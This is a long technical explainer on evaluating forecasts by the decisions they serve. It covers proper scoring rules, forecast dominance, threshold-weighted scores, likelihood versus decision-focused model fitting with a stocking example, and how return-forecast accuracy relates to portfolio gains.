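The function min(c, X) is concave, so spreading the forecasts further apart around the same mean lowers the expected cost or leaves it unchanged. In the frost example, always forecasting 0.6 is calibrated, and so is forecasting 0.3 on low-risk days and 0.9 on high-risk days. No user does worse with the varying forecast, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 reduces their cost from 0.5 to 0.4 a day.

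*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) proves a general version for forecasts of a mean, which include probabilities of yes-or-no events. One calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when it is more variable, in the sense that the average of every convex function is at least as high for its forecasts. If both forecasts are normally distributed, comparing their variances is enough.

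One forecaster can dominate another without knowing everything the other knows. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent, equally variable parts. A forecaster who sees the first two parts dominates one who sees only the third, even though neither could reconstruct the other's forecast.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed, for information sources in general and not only forecasts, that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to signals from the first. A forecaster who has more information and uses it correctly meets this condition, since the extra information can always be discarded. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove a matching result for scores in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, showing that of two correctly specified forecasts, the one based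 on the larger information set has the better expected score.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out three conditions that together guarantee agreement among all proper scores:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Both use correctly specified models.
- Neither model contains estimation error.

Under these conditions and with enough data, one score can rank the forecasts for everyone. Models A and B don't meet the second condition because both are wrong on one kind of day.

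The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As Ehm and colleagues note, a forecast that makes ideal use of its information dominates every forecast based on the same information or less, even if the models behind those other forecasts are wrong. Two imperfect forecasts of the same event can also have a clear order. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, discuss the case in which one forecast lies between the truth and the other forecast. When the forecasts are probabilities, the one in between is at least as good under every proper score. If model A forecast 0.2 instead of 0.15 on low-risk days, no user would be worse off. Proper scores can disagree only when the two forecasts err on opposite sides of the truth or, as with A and B, on different occasions.

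Rankings can also agree because only one loss function is suitable. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) studies forecasts of shares, such as how a budget is divided, and a type of average based on curved distances between them. With at least three categories, essentially only one loss function suits that average, so no other suitable loss function can give a conflicting ranking.

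### How the agreement breaks down

Patton relaxes the conditions one at a time, and each change can alter the ranking. In the example where forecasters have different information, the outcome is the sum of a regular shock of +1 or −1, a crisis that subtracts 5 with a probability of 5%, and noise. One forecaster knows the regular shock in advance, the other knows whether a crisis will occur, and both use their information perfectly. The crisis forecaster scores better than the other under loss functions that emphasize low outcomes, and worse under those that emphasize high ones.

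The two forecasters help with different decisions. The forecaster who sees the regular shock always predicts either 0.75 or −1.25, and the crisis forecaster predicts either 0 or −5. A firm that would close only if it expected a result below −3 can therefore use only the crisis forecasts, while a firm that would expand only if it expected a result above 0.5 can use only the regular-shock forecasts.

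Estimation error has a similar effect. Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five, and fitted two models to 36 observations at a time. The five-lag model had the correct form but more parameters to estimate, while the two-lag model omitted useful information. The five-lag model performed better under squared error and similar losses, and the two-lag model performed better under more strongly asymmetric ones.

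A third simulation, which resembles a choice risk managers face, compares two forecasters of daily stock returns. One tracks changes in the average return but assumes constant volatility, and the other tracks changes in volatility but assumes a constant average return. For the 5% quantile, the return that the worst 5% of days fall below, the volatility forecaster scored better under every loss function Patton tried. For the 25% quantile, which forecaster scored better depended on the loss function.

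Evidence from real forecasts is weaker. Patton compared one-year US inflation forecasts from Federal Reserve staff, professional forecasters and consumers. They ranked in that order under squared error, but the order changed under losses that penalised over-prediction or under-prediction more heavily. None of the differences was statistically significant in a sample of at most 136 quarters, so the data don't show that the forecasters' true ranking depends on the loss function. Patton recommends that anyone who commissions forecasts announce the exact loss function in advance, because a request for "the mean" is compatible with infinitely many loss functions.

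### Giving some outcomes more weight

A user who cares mainly about extreme outcomes can build that concern into a proper score. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each value z by a weight v(z) before adding up:

∫ v(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

A town behind a four-metre flood wall could set v(z) to 1 above four metres and 0 below. The score would then ignore how well a model distinguishes a water level of one metre from two, but it would still penalise a model that forecast a flood when none came. It remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold z, not on the observed water level.

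The log score has a similar variant, the censored likelihood. With the same weights, a forecast's score is the logarithm of its density at the observed level if the water rises above four metres. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gave to lower levels.

The choice of weights can determine which model scores better. Patton simulated stock returns with a long left tail and compared a normal distribution fitted to the past 100 days' returns with the empirical distribution of those returns. The normal distribution scored better when the weights were even or emphasised large gains, and the empirical distribution scored better when they emphasised large losses. An investor who holds the stock might well prefer the empirical distribution.

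Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that grading forecasts only when extreme events occur rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Such grading is common in public debate. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public; the scientists won their appeal.

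In the simulation, a perfect forecaster knows the true distribution of each outcome. An "extremist" uses the same distribution shifted up by 2.5, or 2.5 times the outcome's overall standard deviation. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

| Score and cases graded | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, all cases | 1.22 | 5.90 |
| Log score, largest 5% of outcomes only | 2.30 | 1.88 |
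| CRPS, all cases | 0.46 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| CRPS weighted towards the same high values, all cases | 0.018 | 0.575 |

Selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. If g is the true density and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight v(y) that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to v(y)g(y). Forecasters gain by overstating the probability of the outcomes the evaluator selects. If an evaluator graded frost forecasts only on mornings with frost, a forecaster who always gave frost a probability of 1 would get a perfect score. A grower who followed those forecasts would protect every night. For the grower with expensive protection, that costs 70 a day, compared with 50 using model A and 60 without any protection.

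Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't create this problem. An evaluator can safely examine all the days on which a model gave frost a probability above 0.8, because that group includes the false alarms. Selecting by outcome distorts the results less when events are highly predictable. In the simulation, when the signal was strong enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases.

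Proper weighting, however, reduces statistical power because it discards information about the rest of the distribution. Lerch and colleagues ran tests to choose between a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed t distribution, one of which had generated the data. The ordinary log score was much more likely to identify the true distribution than weighted scores that covered only the far tail. The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains most of this advantage. It states that when one of two candidates is exactly right, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects it more often than a comparison of their likelihoods. Even a user who cares only about extremes may therefore choose better by the ordinary likelihood, provided one of the candidates is close to the truth.

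## Should a model be fitted to the likelihood or to the decision?

A model family contains one candidate model for each value of its parameters θ. Fitting means choosing one of these candidates, either by likelihood or by decision outcomes. When the family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, fitting by likelihood usually also leads to better decisions. When the family does not contain the true distribution, fitting to the decision can save the user a lot of money.

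### Two objectives

Suppose the past outcomes y₁, …, yₙ are independent draws from a true distribution Q. Likelihood fitting chooses the θ that maximises

(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ),

and the user then takes the Bayes act δ(P_θ). Decision fitting chooses the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ c(δ(P_θ), yᵢ),

which is the average cost the user would have paid by following the model on the past data. Researchers who study these methods call the first procedure estimate-then-optimise, or predict-then-optimise, and the second integrated estimation and optimisation.

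With more data, these averages approach expected values. Likelihood fitting then converges to θ_L, which minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P_θ), and decision fitting converges to θ_D, which minimises the expected cost E c(δ(P_θ), Y), where Y follows Q. If the family contains Q, both lead to the best possible action. If it doesn't, θ_L and θ_D can differ, and the expected cost of acting on θ_D is never higher, because θ_D minimises it.

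A user can also skip the model and choose the single action that would have had the lowest average loss on past data, a method called sample average approximation. This works poorly when the best action depends on features such as the weather. If the rule linking features to actions can take any form, the best-scoring rule assigns each past day the action that was best for that day, which doesn't determine what to do on a new day.

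### A shop with the wrong model

Consider a shop that decides each morning how much of a perishable product to stock. Daily demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, each missed sale costs 99, and each unsold unit costs 1. The best order is the 99% quantile of demand, which is 4.61. If the shop orders w, its expected daily cost is

w − 1 + 100e^(−w),

which has its minimum, also 4.61, at that order.

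The shop doesn't know the true distribution and models demand as normal. Maximum likelihood matches the mean and standard deviation of the data, so with enough data it gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The 99% quantile of this distribution is 3.33. A shop that orders 3.33 sells out on 3.6% of days instead of 1%, and pays 5.92 a day.

| Model of demand | Expected log score | Order | Expected daily cost |
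|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 (the truth) | −1.00 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | −1.42 | 3.33 | 5.92 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1.55 | −1.57 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 0.69 | −5.80 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Raising the standard deviation to 1.55 makes the normal distribution a worse description of demand but puts its 99% quantile in the right place. After 100 days, the likelihood would be expected to favour the original normal by odds of about two million to one, yet the shop would save 1.31 a day by using the wider one.

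The last row shows a weakness of decision fitting. A normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.69 leads to the same order as the one above, so it has the same past costs and decision fitting cannot choose between them. But it gives a probability of only 0.2% to demand below 1, which occurs on 63% of days, so a shop that also used it to plan its staffing would plan badly.

### When the family contains the truth

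Now suppose the shop correctly assumes that demand is exponential and only has to estimate the mean. With likelihood fitting, it uses the average of all past demand and orders 4.61 times that average. With decision fitting, it chooses the mean that puts the order at the 99% quantile of past demand, so with 1,000 days of data the order depends mostly on the busiest ten days or so. For that amount of data, the expected regret is about 0.011 a day with likelihood fitting and 0.050 with decision fitting.

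Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that this ordering holds for a wide class of smooth decision problems. Regret varies between datasets and, in a well-specified family, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so they multiply it by n and compare the resulting distributions in large samples. Likelihood fitting has stochastically smaller regret than decision fitting, meaning that its regret is never more likely to exceed any given level. Decision fitting in turn does at least as well as choosing an action without a model. The first result also holds when the action depends on features, and both hold under constraints such as a budget.

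The proof rests on the shape of the cost function near its minimum. At the true parameter θ₀ the expected cost is flat, so a small error in θ gives

regret ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀),

where H measures how sharply the expected cost curves upwards. H is the same for both procedures, so the one with the smaller estimation error has the smaller regret. The Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest variance that a standard estimator can achieve in large samples. Decision fitting has a larger variance because it discards information. For the shop's order, a day with demand of 0.5 and a day with demand of 2 are both simply days when the stock was sufficient.

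The theorem assumes that the cost identifies the parameters, which rules out cases like those in the last two rows of the table. It is also a large-sample result. Elmachtoub and colleagues note that a correct model may need many parameters, and that with little data a small, wrong model might lead to better decisions.

### When the family is wrong

When the family is misspecified, the regret of a fitted model may not shrink to zero. With likelihood fitting, it approaches the regret from acting on θ_L. With decision fitting, it approaches the regret from acting on θ_D, which is never larger. Choosing an action without a model has zero regret in the long run. This reverses the ordering for a well-specified family, although the methods can tie. If the shop uses a normal distribution with its mean fixed at 1, likelihood fitting has an expected regret of about 1.3 a day after 1,000 days, while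 decision fitting has 0.05, the same as with the exponential.

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested both orderings on a shop with five products, where a missing unit costs 5 and a surplus unit costs 1. Demand for product j was normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. Both models assumed a mean of jθ, with θ estimated from the data. The correct model used the true standard deviation for every product, and the wrong one used 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across 50 simulated datasets at each sample size from 10 to 50 observations, likelihood fitting had the lowest regret under the correct model and the highest under the wrong one. Decision fitting came second in both cases.

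With large samples and the wrong standard deviations, decision fitting reduces total regret from about 7.6 to 6.8, on top of a minimum cost of 7.5. Likelihood fitting still finds the true θ of 3, but the shop then orders 7.8 units of the first product when 4.0 would be best. Decision fitting lowers θ to about 2.85, which reduces the excess orders for the first four products but leaves too little of the fifth. Only the method without a model eliminates the regret, because it can set each order separately. In this case, correcting the standard deviations would help far more than changing the training objective.

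The ordering was the same when the shop could stock at most 40 units in total, and when demand for a single product depended on two features. It also held for an investor dividing money between assets to balance a higher average return against lower variance. In that case, the wrong model reversed the order of the assets' risk levels. The investor's results came from 100 simulated datasets at each sample size, which again ranged from 10 to 50 observations.

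### How wrong does the model have to be?

In another experiment with the five products, Elmachtoub and colleagues moved the assumed standard deviations gradually away from the truth. The ranking changed gradually too, and likelihood fitting was still best when the model was nearly right. The large-sample results alone would leave little room for likelihood fitting, because they favour decision fitting whenever θ_L and θ_D lead to different costs, however small the difference, and no real model is exactly right.

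Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, explain this by dividing regret into three parts. The first is the permanent regret from acting on θ_L or θ_D. The second shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the third in proportion to 1/n.

Decision fitting is at least as good as likelihood fitting on the first two parts, for any model. Its advantage on the second comes from the slope of the expected cost. In the stocking example, an order 0.1 below 3.33 adds 0.28 to the daily cost and an order 0.1 above it saves 0.24, so the cost under likelihood fitting varies considerably with sampling error. Near the optimum of 4.61, an error of 0.1 in either direction adds only 0.005.

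Likelihood fitting can do better on the third part if the model is close enough to the truth, because its estimates vary less. Whether this outweighs the other two parts depends on the amount of data. Suppose a slightly wrong model had the same sampling error as the exponential model, but likelihood fitting had a permanent excess cost of 0.01 a day. Decision fitting would need about 3,900 days of data, more than ten years, to do as well on average.

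The 2025 paper compares the two procedures by the probability that their regret exceeds a given level. If the level lies between their permanent regrets, then with enough data decision fitting is almost certain to stay below it and likelihood fitting is almost certain to exceed it. When the model is nearly right, likelihood fitting can be less likely than decision fitting to exceed much higher levels, up to an error that vanishes as the sample grows. A user who mainly fears an occasional very bad fit may therefore prefer likelihood fitting even when its decisions are slightly worse on average in the long run.

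### Decisions with linear costs

In some decisions the total cost is a sum of uncertain unit costs, such as the travel times of the roads on a route. The best action depends only on the average of each unit cost, so a modeller can estimate the averages by least squares, which is maximum likelihood if the errors are normal with constant variance. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that likelihood fitting can have an even larger advantage here, because its regret can shrink faster.

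In the simplest example, a user chooses a number z between −1 and 1 and pays Y times z. The average of Y equals a feature X that the user sees in advance, so the best choice is z = 1 when X is negative and z = −1 when it is positive. In the model, the average of Y is X − θ, and the true θ is zero. An error in θ makes the user choose wrongly when X lies between zero and θ, which gives an average regret of θ²/2.

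Least squares estimates θ from the sizes of all the errors. Decision fitting uses only which side of θ each past X lies on, so all values of θ between two neighbouring observations fit equally well. Hu and colleagues simulated 500 datasets at each of several sample sizes n from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−1.02) with least squares and n^(−0.67) with decision fitting. At these rates, eight times as much data reduces regret to about an eighth with least squares and about a quarter with decision fitting.

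The general rates depend on how often the best and second-best actions are nearly tied, which is described by a number α that is larger when near-ties are rarer. If the family contains the true averages, the regret bounds shrink as n^(−(1+α)/2) for least squares and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision fitting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The example has α = 1.

### How to train on decision losses

Decision-focused learning trains a model on the cost of its decisions. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates the idea with a driver who chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost depends on a feature x. A least-squares line fits the data much better than a second line, but a driver using it would switch routes at x = 4. With the second line, the driver would switch close to the right point, at x = 1.

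A common training objective for such problems is the smart predict-then-optimise (SPO) loss, which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced. If k is the list of true unit costs, k̂ the list of predictions and a*(k̂) the action that looks cheapest under those predictions, the loss is

k·a*(k̂) − k·a*(k).

Decision loss is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best action in hindsight. Suppose a driver chooses between a route with a known cost of 1 and an uncertain route that turns out to cost 1.5. If the model predicts 0.9 for the uncertain route, the driver takes it and the loss is 0.5. If it predicts anything above 1, the driver takes the known route and the loss is zero.

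The loss is hard to minimise because it is flat except for a jump at 1. Models such as neural networks learn by gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps toward a lower loss. Changing a prediction from 0.8 to 0.9 doesn't change the route, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the parameters.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore proposed a substitute, SPO+, that is never below the original loss and has a usable slope:

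max over a of (k − 2k̂)·a + 2k̂·a*(k) − k·a*(k).

For the driver, the SPO+ loss is 2.5 − 2p when the predicted cost p is below 1.25, and zero otherwise. Training on this example therefore raises the prediction to at least 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1. Liu lists several other substitutes, and the PyEPO library provides many of the common ones.

When the action changes smoothly with the forecast, training can use the true decision cost. The chain rule gives the gradient:

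change in cost per unit of θ = (change in cost per unit of action) × (change in action per unit of θ).

The second factor requires differentiating through the optimiser, or working out how the best action responds to a small change in the forecast. For the shop with a normal model, the order is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, so raising the standard deviation by 1 raises the order by 2.33. On a day when the shop sells out, one more unit would have saved 99, so the gradient of the cost with respect to the standard deviation is about −230. On any other day, it is +2.33. At a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient is about −6, so training raises the standard deviation until the shop sells out on only 1% of days.

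These gradients are very noisy. At the best order, about 60% of 50-day batches contain no sold-out day, and each of these pushes the order down. The other batches push it up much further. *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that noisy gradients can make training unstable and that decision losses increase the risk of overfitting. Ranking finished models by past payoffs is similarly noisy.

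Training can also be slow because the computer may have to solve the optimisation problem again for every example at every step. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) solves it less often by using Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each constraint worsens the objective. In its tests, the decisions were at least as good as those of the best methods that call the solver throughout training. Other methods in Liu's review train a network to imitate the solver or to output the action directly.

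Decision fitting also requires the modeller to know the loss each alternative action would have caused. A shopkeeper who records only sales doesn't know how many more customers wanted to buy on sold-out days, and so cannot calculate the loss from missed sales.

### What comparisons of the methods find

Hu and colleagues compared least squares with SPO+ on finding routes through a five-by-five grid with 40 roads. Travel costs depended on five features through a complicated polynomial. They simulated 50 datasets at each sample size, up to 1,000 observations.

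| Model family | Which method had lower regret |
|---|---|
| Correct polynomial | Least squares |
| Straight-line relationship (wrong) | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | Least squares |

The straight-line model did best when trained with SPO+, but its decisions could still be poor in absolute terms. The flexible model could not represent the true relationship exactly either, but when fitted by least squares its regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than the correct model's. A modeller who suspects misspecification can therefore also keep the likelihood and use a more flexible model, instead of training the same model on the decision loss.

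Hu and colleagues point out that SPO+ is guaranteed to find the best decisions only when the model family contains the true averages, and in that case they expect least squares to perform better. The evidence for using SPO+ in a misspecified family is therefore mainly experimental.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that integrated training, which fits the model to the decision, is valuable when predictive accuracy and decision quality are misaligned. Liu adds that it can outperform ordinary training when the model family is misspecified but may learn more slowly when the family is well specified. Fitting to the decision is thus most attractive when the model has to stay simple, for example because people need to understand how it works.

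### When costs change after training

A model trained for one set of costs may do badly under another. Suppose the cost of a missed sale changes from 99 to 9 or 999 and the shop doesn't retrain its model. The shop can still calculate a new order from each normal distribution, but if its model is a rule that outputs only the order, the order stays at 4.61.

| Expected daily cost | Missed sale costs 9 | Missed sale costs 99 | Missed sale costs 999 |
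|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Likelihood-fitted normal (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | 2.30 | 5.92 | 19.83 |
| Decision-fitted normal (mean 1, standard deviation 1.55) | 2.49 | 4.61 | 7.85 |
| Decision-fitted normal (mean 3, standard deviation 0.69) | 3.09 | 4.61 | 10.04 |
| Fixed order of 4.61 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 13.61 |

When a missed sale costs 9, the shop needs the 90% quantile of demand, which the likelihood-fitted normal happens to estimate almost exactly. When a missed sale costs 999, the shop needs a quantile far out in the tail, where that normal is badly wrong and even the decision-fitted normals do better. Fitting by likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions under new costs if the model is wrong. The two decision-fitted normals perform identically at the original costs but differently at the new ones, so the shop could not have used their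 training costs to choose between them.

If the shop has kept its demand data, it can refit the model whenever costs change. With a missed-sale cost of 9 and the mean held at 1, decision fitting would give a standard deviation of 1.02, almost the same as maximum likelihood. Refitting is harder for users who receive only the finished model. Hu and colleagues see an advantage in likelihood fitting because it produces a prediction, which people can examine and use to work out what would happen if the constraints on their decision changed.

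## Do the most accurate financial models make the best investments?

Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% every day. One model always forecasts no change. Its mean absolute error is 1 percentage point, and its user never trades. Another model forecasts either +3% or −3% and gets the direction right 60% of the time. Its error is 2 points when the direction is right and 4 when it is wrong, or 2.8 on average. Yet someone who puts the same sum on every forecast, buying before a forecast rise and selling short before a forecast fall, earns an average of 0.2% a trade. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and buys them back later, which pays off if the price falls.)

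The table adds a third model, which gets the direction right equally often but forecasts only ±0.2%, the true average return given its signal. The log scores are calculated by assuming a normal distribution around each model's forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Expected log score | Average gain per equal-sized trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
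| Always 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.42 | 0 |
| ±3%, right direction 60% of the time | 2.80 | 8.80 | −5.32 | 0.2% |
| ±0.2%, right direction 60% of the time | 0.96 | 0.96 | −1.40 | 0.2% |

The zero forecast beats the ±3% forecast on all three statistical measures and earns nothing. The ±3% forecast gets the size of the move wrong, an error that doesn't matter to someone who trades a fixed sum. But accuracy and profit don't have to conflict. The ±0.2% forecast has the best scores and earns as much as the ±3% forecast.

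### How a forecast becomes a portfolio

Portfolio studies often assume an investor who trades more when the expected return is higher and less when the risk is higher. Let f be the forecast excess return, meaning the return above a riskless rate. Let v be its variance and γ the investor's risk aversion. A mean-variance investor chooses the fraction of wealth w to put into the share by maximising

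w f − ½ γ w² v,

which gives w = f/(γv).

Researchers then grade the model on the returns that this investor would have received. A common measure is the certainty-equivalent return, which Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define as

CER = average return − ½ γ × variance of return.

The certainty equivalent return (CER) is the riskless return that the investor would accept in place of the risky strategy. For an investor with risk aversion γ = 3, a strategy with an average return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 15% is worth the same as a riskless 2.6% a year. The difference between two models' CERs is the highest fee the investor would pay to switch to the better one.

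In the opening example, an investor with γ = 3 who trusts the ±0.2% forecasts takes positions of about seven times their wealth, which gives a CER of 0.69% a trade. If the same investor trusts the ±3% forecasts, they take positions of about 100 times their wealth and lose all of it on the first wrong forecast. But both models have a Sharpe ratio of 0.20 a trade, because the ratio divides the average excess return by its standard deviation, and multiplying every position by 15 scales both equally.

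For an investor who can take positions of any size and knows the variance, squared error turns out to be the right measure. If the model forecasts f and the excess return is r, the investor's payoff after the charge for risk is

(f r − ½ f²)/(γv) = [r² − (r − f)²]/(2γv).

The expression in square brackets is the model's improvement in squared error over a forecast of zero. If v is constant, the model with the lowest mean squared error therefore also gives this investor the highest average utility. When v varies, errors reduce the investor's utility more in calm periods, when the investor takes larger positions. The same improvement in squared error adds four times as much utility in a month with a standard deviation of 3% as in a month with 6%.

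With several assets, f and r become lists of returns, and a covariance matrix Σ replaces v. The investor's loss from forecast errors then depends on

(r − f)′ Σ⁻¹ (r − f),

a squared error adjusted for risk. Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the same ranking in the special case where all the assets are equally volatile and uncorrelated. The same expression appears in the logarithm of a normal density. If two models share the correct Σ and differ only in their forecast returns, one model's lead in expected log score is exactly γ times its lead in expected utility. The likelihood then selects the better model for every investor of this kind.

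Covariance matters because investors can bet on the difference between two similar assets. Suppose two funds each have a true average excess return of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 5%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. The investor again has γ = 3.

| Forecasts for the two funds | Error in each forecast | Positions, as a share of wealth | CER per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.5% (the truth) | 0 | 35% and 35% | 0.18% |
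| 0.7% and 0.7% | 0.2 points | 49% and 49% | 0.15% |
| 0.7% and 0.3% | 0.2 points | 302% and −232% | −0.36% |

The last two models have the same RMSE, but the investor loses 19 times as much from the errors in the last row. Because the funds usually move together, buying one and selling the other looks almost riskless, so the investor takes huge positions when the model wrongly predicts even a small difference in their returns. Salcher and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, which weights each asset's squared error by the size of the investor's position in it. This ignores errors about assets the investor doesn't hold, but it doesn't distinguish errors in the same direction from errors in opposite directions.

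### Direction and profit

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often has about the same RMSE or mean absolute error. They measured the profits from using interest-rate forecasts and found that these profits were only very weakly related to the usual error measures. Firms that buy forecasts with unimpressive error statistics may therefore be acting sensibly.

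One reason is that a forecaster can be useful about direction while hardly reducing squared error. Researchers usually report squared error for return forecasts as an out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error)/(benchmark's total squared error).

The benchmark is usually the average of past returns. When R² is positive, the model has beaten that average on data not used to fit it. In the opening example, where the average is zero, a forecaster who gets the direction right with probability p can achieve an R² of at most

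(2p − 1)².

This R² is 4% for p = 0.6 and only 0.16% for p = 0.52. But trading every day on the 52% forecasts would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.63 before costs. The ±3% model predicts the same directions as the ±0.2% model but has an R² of −780%. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026) attributes the negligible R² of many complex return models to noisy data and the short life of financial patterns.

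*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) also found that trading profits correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of forecast errors. It fitted three models to 45 currency pairs: one based on money and prices, one on purchasing power, and one only on each exchange rate's own past.

The study also argues that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is interest rates: a trader who borrows at 2% to hold a currency that pays 5% still gains about 2% if the currency unexpectedly falls by 1%. The sizes of the moves also matter, so a forecaster who is right on nine days out of ten loses money if each correct forecast earns 0.1% and each wrong one costs 2%.

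A high rate of correct directions can also come from a market that usually rises. In the data of Salcher and colleagues, even simple moving averages of past returns predicted the sign of the US stock market's excess return more than half the time, probably for this reason. A measure from weather forecasting, the Kuipers score, corrects for it:

share of rises correctly forecast − share of falls wrongly forecast as rises.

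If the market rises in 60% of months, someone who always forecasts a rise is right 60% of the time but has a Kuipers score of 0. A forecaster who predicts 70% of the rises and wrongly forecasts a rise before half of the falls is right only 62% of the time but has a score of 0.2. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran show how the score relates to the tests of market timing that finance researchers use. They argue more generally for evaluating economic forecasts through the decisions they serve, as meteorologists already did, and note that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the idea.

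Han (2006) compared return models ranging from a simple vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all of them, to flexible nonparametric models. The more elaborate models fitted the data significantly better but did not consistently produce better portfolios. Investors appeared to do better by predicting only the sign of the market's excess return rather than its size. This makes sense if the models predicted direction with some accuracy but tended to overestimate size, since an investor who relies on the size then takes positions that are too large.

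### The fee for a small R²

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested whether investors could have predicted returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares using standard variables, such as interest rates and the ratios of dividends and earnings to share prices. They re-estimated each model as new data arrived and compared its forecasts with the historical average return. The forecasts began as early as 1927 and ran to 2005. The best monthly R² values were around 0.5 per cent.

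To see what such a number is worth, Campbell and Thompson write the excess return as

r = μ + x + ε,

where μ is the long-run average, x is a part that the investor can predict, and ε is noise. An investor who doesn't observe x always holds the same position and earns an average excess return of S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio of the market. An investor who observes x holds more shares when x is high. The average excess return then rises by

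(1/γ) × (1 + S²) × R²/(1 − R²),

which is close to R²/γ when R² and S are small. The proportional increase is close to R²/S², so the right comparison for R² is the squared Sharpe ratio.

US stocks had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 from 1871, equivalent to 0.37 a year, which is well below the 52% forecaster's. The square of the monthly ratio is about 1.2%. A model based on the smoothed earnings-price ratio, which divides a ten-year average of company earnings by current share prices, had a monthly R² of 0.43%. Since 0.43/1.2 is about 0.36, using this model would raise the investor's average excess return by about 36%. The increase equals 5.2% of wealth a year for an investor with γ = 1 and 1.7% for one with γ = 3.

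Some of this increase compensates the investor for taking more risk. At a mean-variance investor's best position, the penalty for risk is half the average excess return, so the investor would pay a fee of only about half the increase to use the model. That fee is still roughly 2.6% a year with γ = 1 and 0.9% with γ = 3, even though the model explains less than 1% of the variation in monthly returns.

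By the same formula, a monthly R² of 10% would raise the average return of an investor with γ = 3 by almost 4 percentage points a month. Campbell and Thompson advise investors to suspect that regressions with such a high R² are spurious, because the implied profits are too large to believe.

### Where R² and the investor's gain differ

The formula assumes the investor can take any position. Campbell and Thompson also calculated gains for an investor with γ = 3 who could not sell short or put more than 150% of wealth into stocks. This investor estimated the variance from the past five years of returns. The table shows some of their monthly results. The "fixed" models use the valuation ratio itself as the forecast, which avoids estimating any coefficients.

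| Predictor and period | Out-of-sample R² | Gain in utility per year |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio, fixed, 1927–1956 | 1.33% | 1.89% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio, fixed, 1980–2005 | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| Earnings-price ratio, fixed, 1956–1980 | 0.30% | −0.51% |
| Book-to-market ratio with growth, regression, 1956–1980 | −0.62% | 0.43% |
| Dividend-price ratio, regression, 1980–2005 | −1.30% | −3.69% |

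R² and the utility gain have the same sign in 68 of the 93 monthly comparisons and opposite signs in 22. In the other three, one of them rounds to zero. In nine of the 22 conflicts, R² is positive but the investor loses utility, and in the other 13, R² is negative but the investor gains. The comparisons are not independent, because the predictors overlap and share the same three periods. Still, this investor could usually have used R² to judge correctly whether a model beat the historical average.

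Limits on positions explain some of the conflicts. If the investor expects a monthly standard deviation of 4%, any forecast above 0.72% leads to the maximum position of 150%. A model that forecasts 2% when the true average is 0.8% has a large squared error, but this investor loses nothing because both values lead to the same position.

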